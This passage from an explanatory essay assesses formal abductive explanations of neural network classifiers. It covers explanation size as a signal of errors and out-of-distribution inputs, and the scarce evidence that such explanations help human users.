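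A narrower objection still holds, because abductive explanations do not show how a network computes its prediction. Two networks that compute the same function with different neurons always have the same abductive explanations, since the definition refers only to inputs and outputs. Gorji and Rubin treat this as a requirement for a good notion of a reason. It doesn't matter to someone who wants to know why an input gets one class and not another, but finding out which internal steps produced the answer requires a method that examines the network's internals.

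### Explanation size as a warning sign

The size of an explanation can be useful even if nobody reads the explanation itself. Wu and colleagues found that explanations for their fully connected MNIST network averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. For images that an attacker had altered, the averages were 466 and 562, respectively. A likely cause is a smaller margin between the predicted class and its closest rival, which lets the verifier free fewer pixels before the prediction could change.

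One test of whether explanation size can help identify wrong predictions used 1,000 images each from MNIST and a traffic sign data set, half of them classified correctly. For each data set, a simple classifier trained on 700 images learned to recognise wrong predictions from the network's confidence and the size of the explanation. On the other 300, it was right 82% of the time for MNIST and 73% for traffic signs, where guessing would give 50%.

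These figures don't show how much size adds, because the detector also used confidence. When Wu and colleagues tested the two separately, confidence was about as good a signal as size. Errors are also much rarer in practice than in the test, since the MNIST network is wrong on about 6% of images. If the detector were right 82% of the time on both correct and wrong predictions, only about 23% of the images it flagged would be errors.

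Explanation size worked better for recognising inputs unlike the training data. Wu and colleagues gave the convolutional MNIST network 300 photographs from CIFAR-10 and 300 traffic signs, converted to grey and cropped to the size of a digit image. Explanation size had an AUROC of 93% for CIFAR-10 and 98% for traffic signs, higher than the network's confidence in both cases. The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen one of these images has a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit.

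This is an easy test because digit images are mostly black, unlike photographs. Counting grey pixels might work as well, without the 42 seconds that VeriX+ needs on average to explain a digit with this network. A harder comparison, such as digits against handwritten letters, would be more informative.

### Evidence from people

Wu and colleagues leave the question of whether their explanations are useful to humans for future work, as is normal in the field. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability and found that 128 (0.7%) had tested their claims on people. In many of those tests, researchers only asked participants whether they found a method explainable, or compared the method with an obviously worse one.

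*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites an experiment by Bansal and others that tested other kinds of explanation with more than 1,500 participants. People who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was wrong. A formal guarantee could strengthen this effect if users took "proved" to mean that the prediction is correct.

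People may also read too much into what an explanation leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested this with 101 participants who saw explanations of a logistic regression model and 99 who saw explanations of a decision tree. Some questions could be answered from the explanation, and others could not because it lacked the information. Participants overconfidently generalised beyond what the explanations supported, and the explanations that were easiest to understand misled them most.

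An abductive explanation gives one sufficient set of features and can leave out others. Someone told that {1} explains the small network's prediction could easily conclude that features 2 and 3 are irrelevant, although those two together guarantee the same class without feature 1. No published study appears to have measured how often people make this mistake with abductive explanations of neural networks.
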